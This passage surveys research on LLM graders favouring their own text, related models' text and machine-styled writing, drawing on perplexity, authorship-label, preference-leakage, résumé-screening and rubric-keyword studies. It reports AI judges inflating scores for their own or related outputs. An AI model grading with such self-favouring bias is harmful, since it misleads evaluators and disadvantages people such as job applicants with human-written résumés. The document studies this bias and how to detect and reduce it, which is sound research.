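Each p is the probability the model assigned to a token, given all the tokens before it. Suppose the last three tokens of an answer had probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity of this ending is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. An ending of three tokens with probability 0.5 each would have a perplexity of 2.

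Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of Chatbot Arena answers by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Within each group, they compared how often graders and human voters chose a given answer. Four of the six models they could test (Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did.

The researchers then separated pairs that included the grader's own answer from pairs that didn't. For the same four models, the win rates were similar in both sets when the difference in perplexity was the same. All six models assigned lower perplexity on average to their own answers than to other models' answers. Familiarity could therefore produce self-preference even if the grader can't identify its own answers.

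The researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score in the study, or on GPT-3.5-Turbo, because they couldn't obtain perplexities for either. They added models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 series, which also favoured low-perplexity text more than people did. But the collection had no human votes on those models' own answers, so the researchers couldn't repeat the comparison between a model's own text and other text.

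One of the four models doesn't fit the explanation well. Oasst-pythia-12b favoured familiar text more than people did, and its own answers were familiar to it, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. Errors in the human votes may have pushed the score down, as they can for any weak model.

Perplexity also leaves much of a grader's behaviour unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined how the model M-Prometheus-14B chose between answers in different languages. Its preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so that difference accounted for about 9–16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the model was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. This bias concerns language rather than authorship, but it shows that a preference that looks like familiarity can have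 another source.

### Stated authorship

Panickssery and colleagues also tried telling graders who had written each summary, sometimes with the two names swapped. On one news collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested the same idea with ten newer models, and removed writing style as a factor by having each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times. The models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

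When the selections were unlabelled, the researchers found no overall self-preference after correcting for selection quality and grader severity and excluding two graders whose scores barely varied. They take this as evidence against familiarity as a cause, because each model should find its own selections most familiar. But every model chose from the same sentences, so the wording of its own selections was no more familiar. The result is stronger evidence against shared taste, because the models had distinct tastes. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

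For the label test, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections for each grader. Each pair had one selection by the grader and one by another model, which the grader had scored about equally. The grader then scored each selection separately under two labels, one attributing it to the grader and the other to "another language model", so half the labels were false. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

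All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in whether they raised scores for themselves or lowered them for others. These are four of the ten, compared with their scores without labels:

| Grader | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
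| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six graders followed Gemini's pattern. In a further test on full research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label therefore does more than add a fixed bonus to a grader's scores.

Real model names can have a different effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked sets of eight medical answers. They placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other graders did. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, this bias shrank by 0.094 positions. A name may carry a reputation, and a model may not recognise its own name, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous.

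Naming the author can affect scores when a model reviews text marked as its own. This effect can't explain the main medical result, because the graders favoured their own answers when the prompt named no authors.

### Disguised authorship

If surface cues such as word choice cause self-preference, changing them should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using questions about long reading passages. Each grader compared its own answer, a multiple-choice option and a short reason, with another model's answer. Across nearly 6,700 cases where the grader's own answer was wrong and the other was right, the correlation between recognising the wrong answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63.

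The researchers then had a separate model replace two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. All five main graders became more accurate. The paper gives exact figures for four additional graders:

| Grader | Picks the correct rival answer: before → after | Recognises its own answer: before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
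| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The swaps could have helped simply by making the grader's answer worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng made the same kind of changes to pairs of answers by two other models, and found that each grader's preferences shifted much less. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers before and after the changes and saw no difference in quality.

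Word choice therefore affects self-preference, but most of the votes for wrong answers remained. Recognition doesn't explain all of those votes either. Mistral Small rarely identified its own answers, yet it still preferred its own answer about 73% of the time when that answer was wrong. The recognition figures cover all pairs, not just those with a wrong answer, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

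A test on programs supports the same conclusion. Another model rewrote programs written by Llama-3.3-70B in a different style without changing their output. When Llama's own program was wrong and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was right, Llama picked the correct one in 23% of cases before the rewrite and 55% after it. Its recognition rate was about 14% both times. The percentages suggest that there were only 22 such cases, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

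Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the grader paraphrase its rival's answer. Both answers were then in the grader's style, but self-recognition and self-preference went up. The researchers concluded that once the answers no longer differed in style, the graders relied on content and chose the answer they agreed with, an effect they call "shared belief". But paraphrasing may also have weakened the rival's argument, and the human quality check covered only the synonym swaps.

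Mahbub and Feng set style against content by having the grader write a reason for its rival's correct option, and the rival write a reason for the grader's wrong option. The three stronger graders chose the correct option more often than before, which Mahbub and Feng interpret as the graders preferring their own writing. The weaker graders chose it less often. But both results would also occur if graders chose the option with the better reason, because a strong model probably wrote the better reason whichever option it defended.

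Chen, Wang and colleagues removed style differences in another way, by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. The DBG score is the gap between the win rate a grader gives its own answers and the win rate a panel gives them. It fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B.

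Rewriting could lower the DBG score without reducing self-preference. A grader that picks at random scores 30 if the panel gives the grader's own answers a 20% win rate. If rewriting makes the answers more alike and that win rate rises to 40%, the score falls to 10, although the grader still picks at random. This could explain part of the large drop for the small Llama model, whose judgement was probably poor. The researchers checked that the rewritten answers kept roughly the same meaning, but the gap in quality may still have changed.

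### Shared mistakes

A grader can also favour its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake while grading. For example, a model that wrote that yeast gives off oxygen may mark down an answer that correctly says carbon dioxide.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty. A grader that doesn't know which gas yeast produces may choose almost at random between oxygen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide, while a grader with a shared mistake consistently chooses oxygen. Comparing the grader's own wrong answer with any other wrong answer removes the effect of uncertainty but not that of the shared mistake, because the other model may have said nitrogen and the grader would still choose oxygen.

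To check whether shared mistakes explain this preference, one of the stricter tests by Roytburg and colleagues compared only answers that contained the same error. Qwen2.5-72B's excess preference for its own losing answers fell by nearly two fifths, so shared mistakes could explain up to that share of it. Qwen2.5-32B's excess hardly changed, so shared mistakes can explain little of it.

A more capable model can be especially prone to this error, because the questions it gets wrong tend to be hard. In Mahbub and Feng's study, DeepSeek-V3 was among the more accurate graders overall, but its accuracy fell sharply when its own answer was wrong. It gave itself a win rate of 73%, although only 66% of its answers deserved to win.

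A persuasive explanation can also hide a mistake that the grader doesn't share. In one test, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model deliberately write a wrong answer with confident but flawed reasoning, and another model must decide whether both are wrong. This tests how well a grader resists confident prose, but it doesn't directly test for shared mistakes, because the grader may know the correct answer.

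Models can favour answers that match their own habits when a question is open-ended. Wataoka and colleagues describe a user who asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5-Turbo went straight to the list. The human voter preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. The researchers suggest that an advanced model may judge answers of similar quality by how well they fit its own policies. The story-selection experiment found no effect of shared taste, so this preference may matter more when models grade how to answer a user than when they grade creative choices.

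### Training data and attention

Models trained on the same examples should develop more similar wording and standards. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraChat-200k, a large collection of conversations. The fine-tuned models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, respectively. The paper gives two pairs of comparison scores under the same model names, 10.5 and 2.1 in one sentence and 6.1 and 7.6 in another. The first pair probably belongs to the base models. Self-preference appears lower after the shared training whichever pair is used.

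Familiar wording and shared beliefs could each explain the result, because the training could affect either. The training may also have made the two models' answers closer in quality, which would again change an unreliable grader's score. A related problem is that a model trained directly on another's output can become familiar with the other's style.

The same researchers compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with instruction training and one without. They measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a text. Each version gave its own answers more attention than the other version gave them. The researchers suggest that this contributes to self-preference, but they didn't change the attention to see whether the verdicts changed. The extra attention could just as well be a by-product of familiar wording.

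### Separating the causes

Poor judgement and shared mistakes are the best-supported explanation for many votes for wrong answers, but they don't explain all of them. There is also fairly strong evidence that surface wording matters, because self-preference fell when researchers changed the wording but kept the answer almost the same. It is less clear whether wording matters because it is familiar or because it lets the grader recognise the author. Replacing a word can both raise a text's perplexity and make its author harder to recognise, so the synonym experiment can't separate these two explanations.

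The causes may also work together. A model could recognise its own text by its low perplexity, and recognition could then add to a preference that familiarity had already created. Familiar wording could also make a shared mistake more convincing. The correlations between recognition and preference fit all these possibilities, though cases such as Mistral Small make it unlikely that explicit recognition is always necessary.

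An experiment could separate most of these effects by pairing the same correct answer with different wrong ones. Suppose the grader's own answer is wrong, and researchers find three wrong answers by other models to the same question. The percentages are invented:

| Author of the wrong answer | Mistake | Wording | Grader picks it |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Another model | Different from the grader's | Less familiar | 25% |
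| Another model | Same as the grader's | Less familiar | 38% |
| Another model | Same as the grader's | As familiar as the grader's own | 46% |
| The grader | The grader's own | Familiar | 50% |

The shared mistake adds 13 points, familiar wording adds 8, and authorship adds a further 4. To test whether recognition explains those last 4 points, the researchers could ask the grader in a separate prompt which answer it wrote. If recognition is the cause, the extra preference should appear mainly where the grader identifies its own answer correctly. Adding true and false authorship labels to the answers would then show how much the labels change the grader's choice.

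The hardest part of the experiment would be finding enough answers by other models that make the same mistake in equally familiar wording. It would also need answers with a different mistake in familiar wording, in case the two effects reinforce each other. It would only work fully with models for which the probability of each token in a given text is available, because researchers need these probabilities to match perplexities.

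## Model-styled writing by other authors

If familiar wording or shared standards lead a grader to mark its own text higher, they should also raise its marks for text by related models, by models trained on its answers, and by people who have a model polish their prose. This wider bias is harder to prevent than self-preference. A school can avoid using a model to mark essays that the same model wrote, but it usually can't tell which students had a related model edit theirs.

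### Family preference without self-grading

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, looked for family preference in four families of open models: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. In a crossed design, one grader from each family compared texts from all six possible pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. According to the paper, no grader judged text it had written.

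The winner of each comparison received one point. If the grader declared a tie, or changed its verdict when the order of the texts changed, each text received half a point. A family with average support of 50% therefore won as much as it lost.

The obvious test is whether Qwen's grader supports Qwen's texts more than other families' texts. It does, by 62.0% to 46.0%. But Qwen also wrote the strongest answers, so a fair grader would support them more too. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the texts the same and changed the grader:

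family preference = support from the family's own grader − average support from the other three graders

| Family | Own grader's support for this family | Own grader's support for other families | Other graders' support for this family | Family preference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
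| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Qwen's grader shows a bias of 16 points on the uncorrected test and Yi's shows none, but both show the same bias on the corrected test. Yi's answers were the weakest, which hid its grader's preference for them. The average bias over the four families was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

The researchers also checked the result against human judgement by having two people with graduate training in the field compare 400 pairs without knowing who had written them. The two agreed on 266. In a regression on 248 of these pairs, a shared family would raise an even chance of winning to about 59%, with or without the human verdicts included.

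Differences in the graders' skill could still explain some of the corrected test's results. Yi's grader gave its own family's weak texts 49.7%, close to random choice, so its result could come from poor judgement. Qwen's grader changed its verdicts less often than the others when the order changed, and it may have favoured the strongest family more because it was better at detecting the difference in quality. Gemma is the clearest case of family preference, because its own grader placed its texts above average while the other graders placed them below, which neither random choice nor better judgement would produce.

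Position bias probably made the estimates too small. Graders reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and each reversal counted as half a point for each side, whatever the grader's preference. Among the pairs with a stable verdict, family preference averaged 21.1 points. That figure comes mostly from the graders that reversed less often, so it isn't a corrected estimate for all four graders.

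Repeating the experiment with the smaller model of each family as the grader gave 6.6 points, almost the same as the main result. But because both runs used the same answers and the paper lists only two models per family, one of the two sets of graders may have judged its own texts, in which case part of its result would be self-preference.

Family preference can affect which candidate wins. When one grader on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Some of these changes would have happened without family preference, because dropping one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes.

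### Commercial models and their relatives

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, included commercial models and used direct scoring. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. The same models then scored the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and three trained people scored every answer as well. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

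grader's score = severity + β × human score + γ (if the text is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

Here β measures how closely a grader follows the human scores, and the last two terms measure self-preference and family preference. If λ is 0.02, the grader scores a related model's answer 0.02 higher than an unrelated model's answer with the same human score.

The GPT and Claude graders favored models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral graders did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, where small differences determine the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were only 0.02 apart, about the size of the self-preference the study measured.

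With this equation, a preference shared by all language models can look like family preference. If every model grader rates GPT answers higher than people do, the GPT graders will too, and λ will be positive. To check for this, the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from graders in an unrelated family. Family preference remained substantial for GPT and Claude, so a shared preference probably doesn't explain it.

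Llama showed the smallest preference in the crossed design and none in this study. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different formats, and a small preference may be easier to detect in a forced choice than in scores that are nearly all high.

### Models trained on another model's answers

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers written by an existing one, called the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that when the teacher, or a model related to it, grades the student, it gives inflated marks, an effect they call preference leakage.

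The grader and the teacher can be the same model or belong to the same family, or one can descend from the other. A model descends from another if developers made it by training the older model further or by training a new model on the older one's answers.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might have included another model's answers. The three original models then graded the trained copies against each other in pairs on two collections of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

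For each student, the leakage score compares two win rates:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average of both teachers' win rates) / average of both teachers' win rates

The score for a pair is the average excess of its two students. In an invented example, GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so the excess is 10/50, or 20%. If there are no ties, the excess for Gemini's student is also 20%. For evenly matched students, a leakage score of 20% means the two graders' win rates for the same student differ by 20 percentage points.

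| Teachers | Leakage score, Mistral students | Leakage score, Qwen students |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both graders judge the same answers, so these differences can't come from one student writing better. But the score doesn't show which grader is biased. All the high scores involve Gemini. This pattern would appear if Gemini favoured its own student while GPT-4o and Llama were neutral, or if GPT-4o and Llama had similar tastes and each liked the other's student as much as its own.

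Li and colleagues tested the other kinds of relationship on the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, using Mistral students. To test descent, they had a student of each grader write the training answers for a second student. The leakage score for these second students was still 19.3%, or 22.3% when the first students answered new prompts. Scores were lower when the graders were other models from the same families, at 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

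The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% when the student learned to reproduce the teacher's answers, 5.2% when it learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when it was only given a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training. Mixing the teacher's answers with text from other sources reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared.

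The graders couldn't reliably tell which answers came from their own students. Their accuracy ranged from 29.8% to 53.2%, around or below chance. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. So the teacher's style was present in the text, and the graders' preference didn't depend on identifying the source.

Evidence from public rankings is thin. Li and colleagues count the Vicuna models as students of GPT-4. These models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the grader, than on a ranking based on human votes. The comparison covers only three models, and the two rankings use different questions.

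### Tests written by a model

A model can gain a similar advantage by writing the questions. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages for which models have relatively little training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three models translated every text. The researchers ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3 and calculated:

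bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means that the model does better on its own test. The researchers first had an independent translation-scoring program do the ranking, so that none of the three models was a grader. They then let each test's author grade the translations too:

| Model | Bias from writing the test | Bias from writing and grading it |
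|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

When the same model produced the test and did the grading, each of the three models ranked itself first, though at most one could be right. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage came from the test, while most of Claude's came from the grading. An independent grader would not have solved the whole problem, because the choice of texts had already helped their author.

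The researchers trace the advantage to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts were more similar to one another than to other models' texts, even on different topics. Gemini produced badly repetitive text in 22.3% of cases, and models translated their own faulty text better than other models did. Choosing the most varied 50 of the 200 texts reduced the bias, which for GPT-4.1 was −0.30 on the least varied texts and −0.20 on the most varied.

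When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was no larger than 0.15 in either direction. The researchers report a similar contrast for open-ended questions, with almost no bias in English and Korean. That is true for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's bias was −0.21 in both languages, about the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. So a test written in a well-covered language isn't necessarily neutral.

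*Silencer* (2025) studied tests where a model writes both the questions and the answer key. It found that some models score too low on model-written tests in general, so the model that wrote a test may have an advantage partly because its rivals' scores are too low.

### Human and machine descriptions

The comparisons so far have used only text written by models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models choose differently when a person wrote one of the two descriptions. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote new descriptions and also acted as graders. The graders had to recommend one of two products, papers or films, although both descriptions were of the same item. They saw each pair in both orders.

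Human assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written the descriptions. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text:

| Item | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

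The product results are the strongest evidence of bias. People mostly chose the product with the human description, while models nearly always chose the one GPT-4 had described. GPT-4 first reduced each human description to a list of features, and the models wrote their versions from that list so that the facts would stay similar.

People also tended to prefer GPT-4's paper abstracts, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint with partly different models, described its result for papers as inconclusive. The film comparison is weaker still because the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so their versions could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

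The way the researchers counted undecided people also affects the smaller gaps. In the preprint, people chose GPT-3.5's abstract 114 times and the human-written one 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The researchers included the undecided cases in the total and reported that people chose GPT-3.5's abstract 46% of the time, but they left out comparisons in which a model made no clear choice. Without the undecided cases, the figure for people is 53%. The journal version gives the same 29% as the preprint for GPT-3.5's product descriptions, so the researchers probably counted undecided people the same way there. Leaving these people out could remove much of the gap for abstracts, but not the gap for products, where few people were undecided.

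Only 13 assistants took part, with six for each kind of item, and none of them was buying anything. A larger group might give somewhat different percentages, but they would have to differ a great deal to match the models' 89%.

### Résumés with one part rewritten

Résumés allow a closer test because most of their content can stay the same. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into wide use. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one. The same model, acting as grader, then saw only the human summary and its own, in random order, and chose the stronger.

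The researchers report the bias as a difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(grader picks its own summary) − P(grader picks the human summary), at equal quality

The major models had a bias of 67% to 82%. If the two probabilities add up to 1, a grader with a bias of 82% picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. A grader with a bias of 67% picks its own about 84% of the time.

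Xu, Li and Jiang call this self-preference, but a grader that prefers its own summaries to human ones may prefer machine-written summaries in general. Their comparisons between models suggest that this general preference matters more than self-preference for some graders. GPT-4o had one of the largest biases against human summaries, yet showed no consistent preference for its own summaries over other models'. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own, with a bias of 69% when compared with Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 28% when compared with GPT-4o's. A direct test would have GPT-4o choose between a human summary and one by another model.

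The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. A hypothetical 20% chance of being shortlisted would rise to between 25% and 32%. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

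These figures probably overstate the effect in real hiring. The paired test gave the graders neither a job description nor the rest of the résumé. An employer would normally provide both, and a polished summary should matter less when the work histories are identical.

### Which features of style matter

Machine-written text often differs from human text in length, layout, tone and vocabulary at once. To find out which of these a grader rewards, researchers have to change one while keeping the others as similar as possible.

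Li and colleagues did this with the students' answers. They had another model, Qwen 3 8B, rewrite the answers to remove one feature at a time while keeping the meaning. "Style" covered tone, sentence rhythm and punctuation, and "wording" covered vocabulary and the order of phrases. The leakage scores changed as follows:

| Teachers | Original answers | Style removed | Formatting removed | Wording changed |
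|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Removing style or formatting nearly halved the leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair and cut it by a little over a fifth for the Llama and Gemini pair. The researchers conclude that wording matters little, which fits the results for Llama and Gemini but not for GPT and Gemini, where changing the wording reduced the leakage by more than a third.

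The three features also overlap. A model that removes headings has to rewrite some sentences, and any rewriting adds some of the model's style to both students' answers. Having Qwen rewrite the answers without removing any particular feature would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting alone.

A preprint by Laurito and colleagues provides a rougher test of promotional tone. It compared two prompts for product descriptions. One asked for text that would attract buyers, while the other dropped that request and also withheld the product's title. GPT-4 chose GPT-4's descriptions over human ones 88% of the time with the first prompt and 87% with the second. For Llama 3 70B, the figure fell from 89% to 79%. An openly promotional tone may therefore matter to some graders, but most of the preference remained when the prompt didn't ask for it.

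Researchers have mostly tried to keep length constant instead of testing its effect. Laurito and colleagues asked models for abstracts about as long as the originals, because the models' versions were otherwise two to three times as long. Xu, Li and Jiang told the models to write between 32 and 84 words, the range of the middle half of human summaries. The human summaries ran from 3 to 1,216 words, so many pairs still differed greatly in length.

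Length doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least for family preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that longer answers received higher scores, but this link almost disappeared once they took the human scores into account. Adding length to their equation barely changed the estimates of self-preference and family preference.

Other features appear only as statistical controls. The résumé study measured features such as pronouns, emotional tone and the use of long words, but didn't vary them individually. Awuni and colleagues found that an answer's overall similarity to the grader's family in meaning and style did not predict support. Their measure doesn't isolate lists, headings or cautious phrasing, so it can't rule out an effect from those. Answers by a grader's own family were also more predictable to it, and including predictability in the regression reduced the same-family coefficient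 by 61%, but this doesn't establish that predictability caused the preference.

### When the edited text is clearer

A higher mark for a model-edited text isn't bias if the editing made the text clearer. This objection applies to any study that compares an original with a machine-written version and treats the whole difference in marks as bias.

The statistical controls in the résumé study only partly account for differences in quality between summaries. Word counts and the share of long words are weak measures of how well organised a summary is. Two summaries could match on every measure while one was much clearer, and the regression would then count the grader's correct choice of the clearer one as bias.

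Xu, Li and Jiang therefore also recruited 18 people to judge 30 pairs of summaries each. They used these judgments to calculate the same difference between two recalls as Wataoka and colleagues did. This deals with clarity more directly, but mistaken human votes can distort it in the same way.

The crossed design and the leakage experiment address the objection differently, by giving the same texts to different graders, so the texts are equally clear in every comparison. If Gemma's grader supports Gemma's answers more than the other graders do, better writing by Gemma can't explain the difference, although a difference in what the graders value still could. A preference that all the graders share equally cancels out, so neither study would detect it if every model overrated bullet points by the same amount.

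Comparison with human judgement can reveal a shared preference, so the product experiment is important despite its small group of assistants. If GPT-4's descriptions had just been clearer, people should have preferred them too, but they chose them only 36% of the time. For abstracts, people chose GPT-4's version 61% of the time, while models chose it 78% of the time. Better writing could therefore explain some of the models' preference for those abstracts. The remaining 17-point gap is an upper estimate of the bias if undecided people lowered the human figure.

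## Keywords mistaken for competence

Vocabulary can raise a score, much as style can. A student can memorise a subject's terms and list them without understanding them, while another who understands the subject may explain it in everyday words. A grader that treats the terms as evidence of understanding will mark the list too high and the plain explanation too low.

Whether rewarding a keyword is an error depends on what the test is meant to measure. The right term should get credit in a test of medical terminology, but in a test of whether a nurse can recognise an infection, it should get credit only if the answer also conveys the right idea.

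### Naming an idea and explaining it

Suppose an exam asks how a population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic. The rubric has five criteria worth 20 points each, and the teacher could word each of them in two ways:

| Criterion that asks for a mention | Criterion that asks for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Mentions random mutation | Explains that some bacteria become resistant by chance, not in response to the drug |
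| Mentions selection pressure | Explains that the drug kills bacteria that aren't resistant |
| Mentions fitness | Explains that resistant bacteria leave more offspring |
| Mentions heredity | Explains that the offspring are resistant too |
| Mentions allele frequency | Explains that the resistant share of the population grows |

One student writes, "Resistance involves random mutation, selection pressure, fitness, heredity and allele frequency. Through these processes, each bacterium slowly gets used to the antibiotic and survives it." The answer contains all five terms, but its explanation is wrong. The population changes because resistant bacteria outbreed the others, not because each bacterium adapts to the drug.

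Another student writes: "By chance, a few bacteria can withstand the drug before anyone uses it. The drug kills most of the others. The survivors leave more offspring, which take after them, so before long most of the bacteria can withstand it." This answer explains all five ideas without using any of the five terms.

A grader that applies the "mentions" criteria literally gives the list 100 points and the plain explanation 0. The "explains" criteria reverse the scores. The grader follows its instructions both times, so the rubric is at fault for the first result, and a more capable grader would only repeat the error more reliably. A rule that counts words is the extreme case. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a paper on training models with rubrics, gives the example of a company description that must contain "innovation" at least three times. A description of a collapsing business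 passes if it uses the word three times.

Matching words can mislead a grader even when the rubric's criteria are sound. An answer that uses the rubric's words is usually on topic, and a model that learned this pattern in training may rely on it even if the answer makes a false claim. For example, it could match "heredity" in a student's answer to a criterion about offspring and mark the criterion as met without checking what the student wrote about heredity.

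Vague statements can lead to a different grading error. When a student writes only that resistance "involves" selection pressure, the grader can supply the missing explanation itself and give the student credit for it. If it did this for three of the five criteria, the list would score 60 even on the rubric that asks for explanations.

In an early study, *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023) had GPT-3.5 assess answers from two university exams. The model rated vaguely related content more favourably than human graders did. However, the paper describes keyword matching as a weakness of human marking. Markers who look for set terms may overlook a correct but long-winded answer, and the researchers found that the model could help by restating such answers more clearly.

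In one test, the researchers added a statement about a clustering method to an answer, once with the word "minimum" and once with "maximum". GPT-3.5 rated both versions the same, although the statements contradict each other. But neither statement answered the question, so a careful human might have ignored both. The model is also several generations old.

Newer grading prompts address these mistakes. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) tells the grader to score concepts instead of exact terms, and to give no credit where it would have to fill gaps. A German prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tells the grader to accept synonyms and obvious spelling mistakes, but not to count a concept that the student negates or rejects, so "Heredity plays no part" would not count as a mention of heredity. The grader must choose the lower mark in borderline cases. That rule limits generous reading,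 but it could lower the mark of a student whose correct explanation is clumsily worded.

### Essay-scoring programs before language models

Automated scoring rewarded vocabulary long before language models. Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, recognised that a computer could not measure good word choice directly, but it could count the words that were not on a list of common ones. This count is a proxy, a measurable feature that tends to accompany the quality being assessed.

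Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that later programs added up many such proxies, weighted so that the total came close to human scores. E-rater, a program by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), judged vocabulary by the length and rarity of the words. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the books in their homes, which they may not have read.

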